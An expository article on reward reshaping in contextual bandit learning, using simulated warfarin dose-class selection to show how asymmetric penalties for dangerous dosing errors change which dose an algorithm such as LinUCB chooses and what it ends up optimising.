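# Reward reshaping in bandit learning: asymmetric penalties for dangerous errors and their effect on what is optimised

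## Bandit learning, warfarin dosing and what reshaping a reward means

Warfarin is a drug that keeps blood from clotting, and the dose a patient needs is hard to predict. It may be low (under 21 mg a week), medium (21 to 49 mg) or high (over 49 mg). Too much can cause severe bleeding, while too little can let a clot form and cause a stroke. One person may need ten times as much as another, according to *Could Genetics Improve Warfarin Dosing?* (US National Institutes of Health, 2009), and doctors usually start from things like age and weight, then adjust the dose over a few weeks of blood tests.

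A program that chooses each patient's starting dose, and learns from the result before the next patient arrives, is solving what computer scientists call a bandit problem. The name comes from an old nickname for slot machines. The learner pulls one arm at a time and uses the rewards it receives to work out which arm is worth pulling. In the dosing problem, the reward is a number set by the designer, and the learner maximises that number with no other information about which outcomes are better. A designer who thinks bleeding is worse than clotting, or the reverse, therefore has to build that judgement into the reward, usually by penalising one kind of error more heavily. A penalty whose size depends on the direction of the error is called an asymmetric penalty, and changing the reward on purpose, for this or any other reason, is called reward reshaping.

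### Arms, contexts and regret

Each dose class is an arm. The context is what the clinic knows about the patient beforehand, such as her age, her other drugs and perhaps a couple of gene variants. A bandit problem that includes a context is called a contextual bandit. The learner sees the context, picks an arm and receives the reward for that arm only, which is called bandit feedback. If the medium dose turns out to be wrong, the learner does not find out whether low or high would have been right.

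The warfarin set-up that later work copied comes from Bastani and Bayati's *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*. They describe how a learner may drop a good arm after a few unlucky early cases, never try it again, and so never discover the mistake. The learner therefore has to explore sometimes, giving a dose that does not look best in order to learn about it, instead of exploiting what it already believes.

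Regret measures what all this costs. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, define it over $T$ rounds, here $T$ patients, as

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the arm the learner chose for patient $t$ and $a_t^*$ is the arm with the highest expected reward for that patient. To put numbers on it, let the reward be 0 for the right dose class and −1 for a wrong one. By Bastani and Bayati's count, 33% of the patients in the public warfarin data need a low dose, 54% a medium dose and 13% a high one. A learner that ignored the context would then expect −0.67 from low, −0.46 from medium and −0.87 from high. Medium is the best arm. The gap between it and low, meaning the difference in expected reward, is 0.21, and each patient who gets the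 low dose adds 0.21 to the regret. With context, the best arm and the gaps differ from patient to patient, which is the reason for using context at all.

*Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li, 2026) also tests on warfarin but uses simple regret, which is the average shortfall of the learner's final dosing rule and excludes patients' losses during learning.

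### How LinUCB chooses a dose

The warfarin experiments with reshaped rewards mostly use LinUCB, an algorithm that Li and colleagues designed to pick news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. It assumes that the expected reward of an arm is a weighted sum of the patient's features, and in its basic form each arm has its own weights. The features form a list $x$ of $d$ numbers. For every arm $a$, the algorithm stores a $d \times d$ matrix $A_a$, initially the identity matrix, and a list $b_a$ of $d$ numbers, initially all zero. When a patient arrives, the algorithm goes through four steps.

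1. For each arm it estimates the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero that keeps the estimates tame while data are few: $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$. The predicted reward is $x^\top \hat\theta_a$.
2. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that the arm's score is
$$p_a = x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}.$$
3. It gives the dose with the highest score, breaking ties arbitrarily, and observes the reward $r$.
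4. It updates the record of that one arm: $A_a \leftarrow A_a + x x^\top$ and $b_a \leftarrow b_a + r x$.

The square root is large when the arm has had few patients resembling this one, and it shrinks as they accumulate. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. Li and colleagues derive $\alpha = 1 + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true expected reward differs from the prediction by more than the bonus. A 5% chance gives an $\alpha$ of about 2.36. They add that this may be larger than necessary, and in practice people tune it. The algorithm adds the bonus directly to a predicted reward, so an $\alpha$ that suits penalties of 1 may not suit penalties of 10.

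A simple example shows how the bonus affects the choice of dose. Suppose the only feature is the constant 1 and $\alpha$ is 1. All three arms start with a predicted reward of 0 and a bonus of 1, so the first choice is arbitrary. Suppose the algorithm chooses medium and that dose is wrong. Then $A$ goes from 1 to 2 and $b$ from 0 to −1, the predicted reward drops to −0.5, and the bonus shrinks to 0.71. Medium now scores 0.21, while each untried arm scores 1, so the second patient gets low or high. She would have got one of them even if medium had been right, because medium would then have scored only 0.71. She therefore receives her dose partly to provide information about an untried arm.

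### The warfarin data and the standard reward

The data come from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which pooled records of about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups in nine countries. The consortium published its own dosing formula in *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009). The records of 5,528 patients include the stable dose that doctors eventually reached, along with demographics, diagnoses, other medications and variants of two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1. Bastani and Bayati built 93 features from these and used the consortium's cut-offs for the dose classes.

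Papers differ on the share of patients who need a medium dose. The consortium counted patients who needed exactly 21 or exactly 49 mg a week among the extremes, which puts 46.2% of patients there, and Bastani and Bayati's 54% for the medium class fits that count. In Vats (2021), *Estimation of Warfarin Dosage with Reinforcement Learning*, a medium dose is right for about 61% of the same 5,528 patients. Patients exactly on a boundary probably account for the difference. On either count, giving everybody 35 mg a week (5 mg a day, the doctors' usual starting dose) is right more than half the time, which is the baseline a learner has to beat.

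A penalty table sets out the reward for each pair of dose needed and dose given. The standard one is very plain.

| Dose needed | Low given | Medium given | High given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Medium | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| High | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Bastani and Bayati chose a reward of 0 for a correct dose and −1 for a wrong one so that regret would count wrong doses. *Provably Efficient High-Dimensional Bandit Learning with Batched Feedbacks* (2023) uses the same reward. *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit* (Huang, Downs and Rahmani, 2024) uses 1 and 0 instead, which leaves regret unchanged.

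Look along the top row. If a patient who needs 15 mg a week gets a medium dose of 35 mg, the reward is −1. If she gets a high dose, more than three times what she needs, the reward is also −1. An error of two levels costs exactly as much as an error of one. Xiao (2019), in *Online Learning to Estimate Warfarin Dose with Contextual Linear Bandits*, names this as a weakness and tries −2 for the two-level errors. Clinicians had raised a similar worry with Bastani and Bayati: a doctor who starts everyone on the medium dose can never be wrong by two levels, and a learner can. (After 5,000 patients their own algorithm was making such errors for about 0.7% of patients.)

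The table is also symmetric. Giving a high dose to someone who needs a low one risks a bleed, and the opposite error risks a clot, but both carry a penalty of 1. The classes don't reflect the size of an error very well either. A fixed dose of 35 mg counts as right for a patient who needs 48 mg, a miss of 13 mg, but wrong for one who needs 20 mg, a miss of 15 mg. *Catching a Moving Subspace* (2026) avoids this second problem by making the reward the negative of the deviation from the therapeutic dose, but it still penalises overdoses and underdoses of the same size equally.

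*Estimation of the Warfarin Dose* (2019), a Stanford University course assignment with the same set-up as Xiao's and Vats's papers, reverses the risks by stating that low doses lead to bleeding and high doses fail to prevent clots. Vats repeats half of this mistake. It is harmless under the symmetric table, but with an asymmetric penalty it could lead to the larger penalty being applied to the wrong type of error.

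Doctors eventually found the right dose for each of these 5,528 patients, so warfarin dosing is not truly a bandit problem, as Bastani and Bayati concede. They simulate bandit feedback by hiding the right dose. The simulation compares the chosen arm with the patient's true class and returns only a 0 or a −1. Bastani and Bayati picked warfarin because the right dose is known. Medical data usually don't show what another treatment would have done, but here, as Huang and colleagues note, the outcome of every possible dose is available under such a reward.

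Because the data include the dose each patient needed, anyone studying reshaping can write a new penalty table and score every patient under it. But no patient took the dose the learner picked, so no bleed or clot in the records can be traced to that choice, and any figure for harm in these simulations has to come from the designer's penalties.

### What the designer wants and what the learner gets

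The true objective is what the designer wants, such as the least expected harm to patients. The training reward is the number the learner receives. An evaluation measure is what the researchers report at the end, such as the share of wrong doses. These are easy to confuse with the 0/−1 table. In Xiao's runs, the fixed dose is right for 61.58% of patients and has an average regret of 38.42%. The two add up to 100% because regret there is the error rate.

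If a new reward table halves every penalty but every patient gets the same dose as before, regret halves although no patient is better off. Vats recomputes regret for every model under the new penalties, so regret may fall after reshaping because the doses improved or because the penalties for errors shrank, and regret alone does not show which. The fraction of incorrect doses keeps its meaning across tables, though it does not measure how bad the errors are. Vats's regret also has a different baseline from Xiao's. It compares the chosen arm with the one that a linear model fitted to all the patients would pick, so a wrong dose that the linear model would also have given adds no regret.

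The true objective is the hardest of these to determine, because often nobody has written it down. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest treating a designed reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. On that view, a penalty of 2 for two-level errors is decent evidence that the designer thinks them worse than one-level errors, but much weaker evidence that they are exactly twice as bad.

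### Two senses of reshaping

People use "shaping" and "reshaping" for two quite different things, and the difference decides what would count as success.

Sometimes the designer adds a reward to guide the learner but keeps the objective fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the designer adds a term $F$ to the task reward $R$, trains the learner on $R + F$, and still judges it on $R$ alone. This is meant to help a learner that would otherwise get too little feedback, or get it too late. At other times the designer changes the objective because the old reward was not the right thing to maximise. Bahrpeyma treats replacing $R$ as a separate mechanism and uses the word "shaping" only for the additive kind.

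However, we cannot distinguish guidance from a change of objective by the algebra alone. Xiao's table is the standard table plus an extra −1 for two-level errors, so we can write it as $R + F$. The distinction depends on which reward the designer would use to judge the finished dosing rule.

Suppose a patient's features leave a 45% chance that she needs a low dose, 35% that she needs a medium one and 20% that she needs a high one. Under the standard table, low is the best arm, with an expected reward of −0.55 against −0.65 for medium. If the reward for two-level errors is changed to −2, low falls to −0.75 and medium, still at −0.65, becomes the best arm. Choosing medium instead of low raises the chance of a wrong dose from 55% to 65% but lowers the chance of a two-level error from 20% to zero. The new table therefore suits a designer who mainly wants to avoid two-level errors, but not one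 who still wants the fewest wrong doses.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, warn that a reward added to guide learning can change the objective without anyone noticing. The designer is pleased that learning is faster, but the added reward has changed the ranking of policies (rules for choosing actions) and lowered the best performance the learner can reach. They judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed on self-driving cars used some form of shaping. They advise defining the true reward separately from any shaping reward and reporting results under both, though they admit that the distinction is unclear when nobody has stated the true objective.

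Warfarin dosing is in that position. Bastani and Bayati suggest a reward based on the cost of treating the consequences of underdosing and overdosing, which is plainly a different objective. Vats's reshaped table is harder to classify. The argument for it is about harm, which makes it a change of objective. But one of the two measures is still the fraction of incorrect doses, which is how one would judge a table meant to guide learning towards the original objective.

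## Which reward changes leave the best action unchanged

A reward added purely as guidance should not change which dose is best. Most of the theory about when this holds comes from reinforcement learning, in which a learner makes a chain of decisions and each decision affects the situation it faces next. A bandit is the special case in which decisions don't affect later situations, and the general result reduces to a very simple one there.

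### A bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. It was rewarded for the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and was not punished for the rest.

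Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplify this to a bicycle on a short track. Every step gives a reward of −1, except the last step, into the goal, which gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back then earns 1 each time, so a learner that repeats this forever collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes the problem, because the round trip then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the bonus was added.

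### The 1999 theorem

The general form of that repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Let $\Phi$, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state, meaning each situation the learner can be in. When action $a$ takes the learner from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

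to the ordinary reward. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. This is potential-based shaping. On Klassen's track $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, until the last.

The theorem says that every policy that is optimal with $F$ added is also optimal without it, and the other way round. One can see why by adding up the rewards along a path. The learner gains the potential of each state on arriving there and loses the same amount on leaving, so everything in the middle cancels. If $U$ is the total discounted reward over $N$ steps without shaping, the total with shaping is

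$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The learner does not choose its starting state $s_0$, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. If the process never ends, $\gamma < 1$, and the potential is bounded, then the term for the last state tends to zero, and every policy's total shifts by the same amount. Klassen points out that this holds for bad policies as well as good ones, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. This is reassuring because learners rarely reach the optimum.

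The second half of the theorem, which people sometimes overstate, says that the potential-based form is necessary. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input features for machine learning, restates the exact clause: if $F$ is not potential-based, then there exist some transition probabilities and some reward function for which no policy that is optimal with $F$ is optimal without it. So the form is necessary for a guarantee made without knowing anything about the environment, but a bonus of another form may do no harm in a particular problem. Ng and colleagues write in their abstract that other transformations "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made".

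A designer who knows that certain moves are impossible, for example that a robot on a grid cannot jump across the room, may still be limited to potential-based shaping. The original proof that no other added term is safe for every reward needed every move to be possible. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves the same result, with a bounded potential, under the much weaker assumption that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions might lead to them.

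### What is left with a single decision

In the warfarin simulations each patient gets one dose class, the learner collects a reward, and the case is over. Treat the patient's features $x$ as the starting state and "case over" as the end state. The potential-based term is then

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(x),$$

and the dose doesn't appear in it. Low, medium and high all receive the same addition. It makes no difference if we treat the stream of patients as one long chain in which the next state is the next patient, with features $x'$. The term $\gamma\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$ then varies with whoever happens to walk in, but the dose given to this patient has no influence on who that is, so its expected value is again the same for every arm.

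Shaping can change the best action if different doses lead to different end states, say "bled", "clotted" and "well", and the designer assigns a potential to each. Grześ (2017) gives an example in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. One action ends in a state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another ends in a state with reward 100 and potential 10. The second action is better, but with shaping the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the first wins whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. Because the episode ends there, no later step subtracts the potential of 1,000. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. In the dosing example, this removes the potentials on the end states and leaves only $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for every dose. Without the remedy, potentials on outcomes work the same way as a table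 of penalties.

An added term preserves the best arm for every possible reward function if and only if its expected value is the same for all arms. Let $r(x,a)$ be the expected true reward of arm $a$ for a patient with features $x$, and let $F(x,a)$ be the expected value of the added term. If $F(x,a)$ is the same for all arms, adding it changes every arm's expected reward by the same amount, so the best arm stays best. Now suppose it differs for some pair of arms, so that $F(x,a) - F(x,b) = D > 0$. Consider a true reward with $r(x,b) - r(x,a) = D/2$ and every other arm too far behind to matter. Arm $b$ is best under this reward, but after $F$ is added, $a$ beats $b$ by $D/2$.

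The theorem of Jenner and colleagues leads to the same conclusion less directly. They show that a safe $F$ must have the same total along any two infinite paths from the same starting state. In a one-decision problem, the paths differ only in the arm chosen at the start and nothing happens afterwards, so the totals are equal only if $F$ is the same for every arm.

An asymmetric penalty cannot meet this condition in any case where it could apply. For example, an extra penalty for giving more than the patient needs never falls on the low dose, because no dose class is lower, but it falls on the high dose whenever the patient needs less. So $F$ differs between arms for every patient who has any chance of needing less than the high dose, and the penalty is never guaranteed safe in the theorem's sense. It may well leave a particular patient's best dose unchanged, but the designer must know something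 about the true rewards to be sure of that.

The designer can add any amount to the reward without changing the best dose, as long as the amount depends on the patient and not on the dose. Examples are adding a bonus of 5 for every patient over 70, or scoring doses 1 and 0 instead of 0 and −1, which adds 1 to every reward. In longer tasks, however, Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when episodes can end. A learner that receives a little extra reward per step can collect more by prolonging the episode. This problem does not arise in a bandit because every case lasts exactly one step.

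The same freedom exists in language model training, where the prompt corresponds to the patient and the reply to the arm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which presents a method for training a model on people's choices between replies, proves that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt. It also proves that they predict the same choices, because $f(x)$ cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) describes this method as entirely a contextual bandit method, so the bandit condition applies here too, even though the number of possible replies is astronomically large.

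Multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves the best action unchanged. This is consistent with the proof above, even though multiplying by 10 amounts to adding $9r$, which differs between arms. The proof concerns a term fixed in advance and added regardless of the true reward, whereas $9r$ is proportional to the true reward and so can never favour the wrong arm.

### Shaping as a starting value

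Potential-based shaping in a bandit adds the same amount to every arm. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains the effect of such shaping by comparing two learners that keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. One receives the shaping rewards in addition to the ordinary rewards. The other receives only the ordinary rewards, but its estimates start higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates, so the second learner's estimates stay exactly $\Phi(s)$ above the first's. If the learners choose actions by the differences between their estimates, as nearly all common methods do, they also behave identically.

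For example, suppose one patient type has potential 1, every estimate starts at 0, and the learner moves an estimate halfway towards each new reward. The learner gives the medium dose, which is correct, so the true reward is 0. Shaping subtracts 1 from that reward, so the estimate for medium falls to −0.5 while those for low and high stay at 0. If all three estimates instead start at 1 and there is no shaping, the same dose lowers the estimate for medium to 0.5 and leaves the others at 1. In both cases medium is 0.5 below the untried doses, so a learner that always picks the dose with the highest estimate will try one of them next, even though medium was correct. With neither shaping nor a raised start, medium would have stayed level with the others.

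The guarantee covers only which action is best, so the choice of potential can still affect how quickly the learner finds it. Wiewiora warns that a poor choice can slow learning, because starting estimates that are too low may greatly delay the first arrival at a goal. Müller and Kudenko show how much the starting estimates matter on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each square as the potential, which should be the best possible guidance. When the estimates started at −1 or 1, the learner had still not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 gave fast convergence, but performance took much longer to settle. Starting at 0.01 fixed that problem.

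A state-only potential cannot express a preference for particular doses. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that shaping with such a potential lowers every action's estimate in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the highest stays highest. Researchers have since extended potentials to actions. In a bandit, training on $r(x,a) - \Phi(x,a)$ lowers each arm's estimate by a different amount, and the learner has to add $\Phi(x,a)$ back before it compares arms. An asymmetric penalty could be used this way, purely to guide learning, but the designer would then have to remove it when choosing a dose. A designer who penalises overdoses because they are dangerous would not want to do that.

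### How much a reshaped reward can cost

The proof above shows that some true reward goes wrong under any penalty that differs between arms. It does not show how badly. For that, let $a^*$ be the best arm for a patient under the true reward and $\hat a$ the best arm under the reshaped one. Since $\hat a$ does at least as well on the reshaped reward,

$$r(x,\hat a) + F(x,\hat a) \ \ge\ r(x,a^*) + F(x,a^*).$$

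Rearranging gives

$$r(x,a^*) - r(x,\hat a) \ \le\ F(x,\hat a) - F(x,a^*) \ \le\ \max_a F(x,a) - \min_a F(x,a).$$

The left side is the true reward lost by optimising the reshaped reward. The right side is the spread of $F$, the difference between its largest and smallest values across the arms. So the loss on any patient is at most the spread. If the spread is smaller than the gap in true reward between the best arm and the runner-up, the best arm stays best, because $F$ cannot close that gap.

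In the earlier example, the patient's chances of needing a low, medium or high dose are 45%, 35% and 20%. An extra penalty of 1 for two-level errors changed her best arm from low to medium, which increased the expected number of wrong doses by 0.10. The expected value of that penalty is −0.20 for low, 0 for medium and −0.45 for high. The spread is therefore 0.45, so the bound on the loss, measured in wrong doses, is also 0.45.

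The bound is loose here because the high dose widens the spread but never becomes the best arm. With an extra penalty of $k$ instead of 1, the spread is $0.45k$, so the best arm is guaranteed to stay best for $k$ below about 0.22. In fact low stays best until $k$ reaches 0.5. Finding that figure requires comparing the arms in pairs. Medium overtakes low once its $F$ exceeds low's by more than 0.10, the amount by which medium originally trails. The spread is a cruder test, but a designer can use it at the start of a dosing trial, before knowing which arm is best.

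The gap in expected reward between the best dose and the next best varies between patients, so a modest penalty may change the choice for a borderline patient but not for one whose features clearly favour one dose. Changing the choice for a borderline patient loses little true reward, because the gap is small.

The argument extends to a learner that still makes mistakes. For any arm, the true shortfall is at most the shortfall in the reshaped reward plus the spread. Over all patients, true regret is therefore at most the regret on the reshaped reward plus the sum of the spreads. An algorithm such as LinUCB might bring its regret per patient on the reshaped reward close to zero and still lose 0.10 of true reward on every patient like the one above, a loss that could not be detected from its own records.

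### Keeping the order of outcomes is not enough

Clinicians can often rank outcomes with confidence even when they cannot put numbers on them. But when outcomes are uncertain, two sets of rewards that respect the same ranking can make different actions best.

Changing the rewards can change the best arm even when the outcomes stay in the same order. Suppose arm A always gives −1, while arm B gives 0 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. B's mean is −0.8, so B is the better arm. If −2 is recoded as −4, B's mean falls to −1.6 and A becomes the better arm. A is better whenever the worst outcome is scored below −2.5. Two doctors who rank the outcomes identically, but score the worst one at −2 and −3, should therefore use different arms.

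If each arm always led to the same outcome, the ranking of outcomes would be enough to identify the best arm. When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that changes that preserve only the order of rewards can change which policy is optimal. To preserve every preference between gambles, the designer can only multiply the reward by a positive number and apply a restricted kind of potential-based shaping. In a one-decision problem, that means multiplying all rewards by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each.

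The same catalogue includes a more permissive rule for a designer who cares about only one fully known problem. In a bandit, the designer can pick any ceiling for each patient, give the best arms an expected reward equal to that ceiling, and give every other arm a lower expected reward. Many reward tables satisfy this rule, including many asymmetric ones. However, the designer must already know the best arm for each patient, which is what the learner was supposed to find out.

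Raising an arm's good outcome can also offset a doubled penalty and keep the arm's mean unchanged. If the bad outcome of arm B goes from −2 to −4, raising the good outcome from 0 to about 1.33 brings the mean back to −0.8. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution, and they show that it stops working when the probabilities change. For a patient whose chance of the bad outcome under B is 0.45 instead of 0.4, the original rewards give B a mean of −0.9, still better than A. The adjusted rewards give about −1.07, which is worse than A. In warfarin dosing, the probabilities differ with each patient's age, genes and other drugs, so no single table of adjusted rewards works for every patient.

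### Manipulating the reward on purpose

*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) describes an adversary who intercepts each of a bandit learner's rewards and adds an amount to it. The adversary wants the learner to pull a chosen target arm as often as possible while altering the rewards as little as possible. In one version, the adversary minimises the sum of the squared alterations plus a fixed penalty for each pull of another arm. Adding the same amount to every arm's reward would not change which arm is best, so an adversary who wants a lasting effect has to favour the target by more than the true gap between its average reward and the best arm's. The target need not be the worst arm, and the adversary may not be trying to maximise the learner's regret.

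## How an asymmetric penalty changes the dose chosen

An asymmetric penalty mostly affects borderline patients, whose features leave real doubt about the dose they need. The penalty table determines how much doubt is enough to change the dose, and in which direction.

### Expected reward under a penalty table

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for choosing when some errors cost more than others. For each option, multiply its cost in each possible situation by the probability of that situation, add up the products, and take the option with the lowest total. A penalty table is a cost table with minus signs, so here the best dose is the one with the highest expected reward. Let $p_L$, $p_M$ and $p_H$ be the chances that the patient needs a low, medium or high dose, and let $r(j,a)$ be the reward when she needs dose $j$ and gets dose $a$. The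 expected reward of dose $a$ is

$$r(a) = p_L\, r(L,a) + p_M\, r(M,a) + p_H\, r(H,a).$$

A bandit learner receives only one entry of the table per patient, but the average reward for a dose over many similar patients approaches this sum, so the learner ends up maximising the sum. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) extended the kind of simulation used for warfarin to more than 500 datasets, including some in which different errors have different penalties.

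The table below is the one Vats describes for warfarin. The largest penalty is for giving a low dose to someone who needs a high one, because Vats considers a clot the greater danger.

| Dose needed | Low given | Medium given | High given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Medium | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| High | −3 | −0.75 | 0 |

Take a patient with a 55% chance of needing a low dose, 25% of needing a medium one and 20% of needing a high one. Under the standard 0/−1 reward, low has an expected reward of −0.45, medium −0.75 and high −0.80, so low is best. Under the new table the sums are

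$$\begin{aligned}
r(L) &= 0.25(-0.75) + 0.20(-3) = -0.7875,\\
r(M) &= 0.55(-0.75) + 0.20(-0.75) = -0.5625,\\
r(H) &= 0.55(-1.5) + 0.25(-0.75) = -1.0125.
\end{aligned}$$

A medium dose is now best, although she is more than twice as likely to need a low dose as a medium one. About three quarters of the expected penalty for a low dose comes from the one-in-five chance that she needs a high one. Elkan's example of the same effect is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

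### How sure the learner must be to give a low dose

For low to beat medium, its expected penalty has to be smaller:

$$0.75\,p_M + 3\,p_H < 0.75\,p_L + 0.75\,p_H.$$

Dividing by 0.75 and collecting terms gives

$$p_L > p_M + 3\,p_H.$$

Under the 0/−1 reward, the condition for choosing the low dose was $p_L > p_M$. Under the asymmetric penalty, 0.55 would have to exceed 0.25 + 0.60 for the patient above, and it doesn't. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the new condition is equivalent to $p_L > 0.5 + p_H$. A patient with no chance of needing a high dose should get the low dose if she is more than 50% likely to need it. If she has a 20% chance of needing a high dose, the threshold is 70%.

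A high dose beats a medium one when $p_H > p_L + p_M$, which means the patient is more than 50% likely to need the high dose. The standard is therefore stricter for a low dose than for a high one under this table, as one would expect if its designer feared clots.

More generally, if a one-level error costs $c$ and a low dose for a high-need patient costs $u$, low beats medium when

$$p_L > p_M + \left(\frac{u}{c} - 1\right) p_H.$$

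The penalty for the opposite extreme error does not appear in this condition. It affects only the choices that involve the high dose.

If the two extreme penalties are swapped, so that a low dose for a high-need patient costs 1.5 and a high dose for a low-need patient costs 3, the ratio $u/c$ falls from 4 to 2. The condition for choosing the low dose then loosens to $p_L > p_M + p_H$, which this patient meets because 0.55 exceeds 0.45. Her expected rewards are about −0.49 for low, −0.56 for medium and −1.84 for high, so she gets the low dose again. Vats's text and printed table disagree on which error carries the doubled penalty. The text puts it on the low dose for a high-need patient, while the table puts it on the high dose for a low-need patient, so anyone who copied the table instead of the text would dose this patient differently.

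### Why the middle dose gains

A medium dose is never wrong by two levels. Raising the penalties for two-level errors (giving a low dose when a high one is needed, or the reverse) therefore lowers the expected reward of low and high doses but doesn't change that of a medium dose. This is true whichever of the two errors the designer considers worse.

If patients were spread evenly over every possible combination of the three chances, each dose would be best for a third of them under the 0/−1 reward. Under the reshaped table, medium would be best for five eighths, high for a quarter and low for an eighth. Swapping the extreme penalties would exchange the shares of low and high and leave medium's unchanged. The size of the extreme penalties determines how much medium gains, and their asymmetry determines which of the other doses loses more. Real patients are not spread evenly, so these shares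 do not predict how often each dose would be best in practice.

Penalising larger errors more heavily pulls the choice somewhat towards the middle, even when the penalties are symmetric. *Noncrossing Ordinal Classification* (2015) illustrates this with a case that could belong to any of four ordered classes. Class 1 is the most probable class (the mode), but its probability is below 50%, while classes 1 and 2 together exceed 50%. Class 2 is therefore the median, which is the best choice when the penalty is proportional to the number of levels missed. With three doses, proportional penalties favour the low dose only when the chance of needing it exceeds 50%. The patient in the example has a chance above 50%, so these penalties would leave her on the low dose. She moves to medium because the table's penalty for a two-level underdose is four times that for a one-level underdose, rather than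 twice.

*Adaptive Margin Ordinal Loss* (2026) calls a model's tendency to choose the middle class "center-class hedging" and treats it as a fault to be trained away. It can be a fault, for example if the model picks the middle because it has learned little about the cases. But if two-level errors are as harmful as the penalty implies, the medium dose is the correct choice for a patient whose best dose is uncertain, and training this behaviour away would do harm. Counting how often the learner picks medium is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

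Consider what 100 patients with the same chances would receive.

| Dose given to all 100 | Right | One level under | Two levels under | One level over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Medium | 25 | 20 | 0 | 55 |

Moving from the low dose to the medium dose prevents 20 two-level errors and adds 50 one-level errors, so the number of wrong doses rises from 45 to 75. Because this adds 2.5 one-level errors for each two-level error prevented, the change is worth making if a two-level underdose is more than 2.5 times as bad as a one-level error. The designer therefore needs to estimate this ratio only well enough to tell whether it exceeds 2.5.

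The direction of the errors also changes. The low dose gives nobody too much warfarin, but the medium dose gives too much to 55 patients, more than half the group. A penalty meant to prevent clots has therefore exposed them to a higher risk of bleeding. The table penalises each of these errors by 0.75, and whether that value is appropriate matters as much to the outcome as the more noticeable penalty of 3.

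### Why reshaping cannot raise the best possible accuracy

If a learner knew each patient's true probability of needing each dose, training it on a reshaped reward could not make it right more often. Under the 0/−1 reward, the expected reward of dose $a$ is $-(1-p_a)$, where $p_a$ is the probability that the patient needs dose $a$. The dose with the highest expected reward is therefore the one the patient is most likely to need, and no rule that uses the same information can be right more often. Any other reward table leads either to the same dose or to one the patient is no more likely to need.

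*When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (2017) shows that the converse also holds under its assumptions: choosing the most probable class is the best policy for every set of probabilities only when all errors cost the same. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that most of the machine learning literature simply takes the most probable class, even though this rule suits only equal costs.

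Vats nevertheless found slightly fewer wrong doses with the reshaped reward. This is possible despite the ceiling because LinUCB only estimates the true probabilities and also has to explore. It can therefore fall short of the ceiling under the standard reward, and a different reward could happen to bring it closer. The gain could also be due to chance. It cannot be a benefit of penalising dangerous errors as such, because those penalties can only lower a well-informed learner's accuracy or leave it unchanged.

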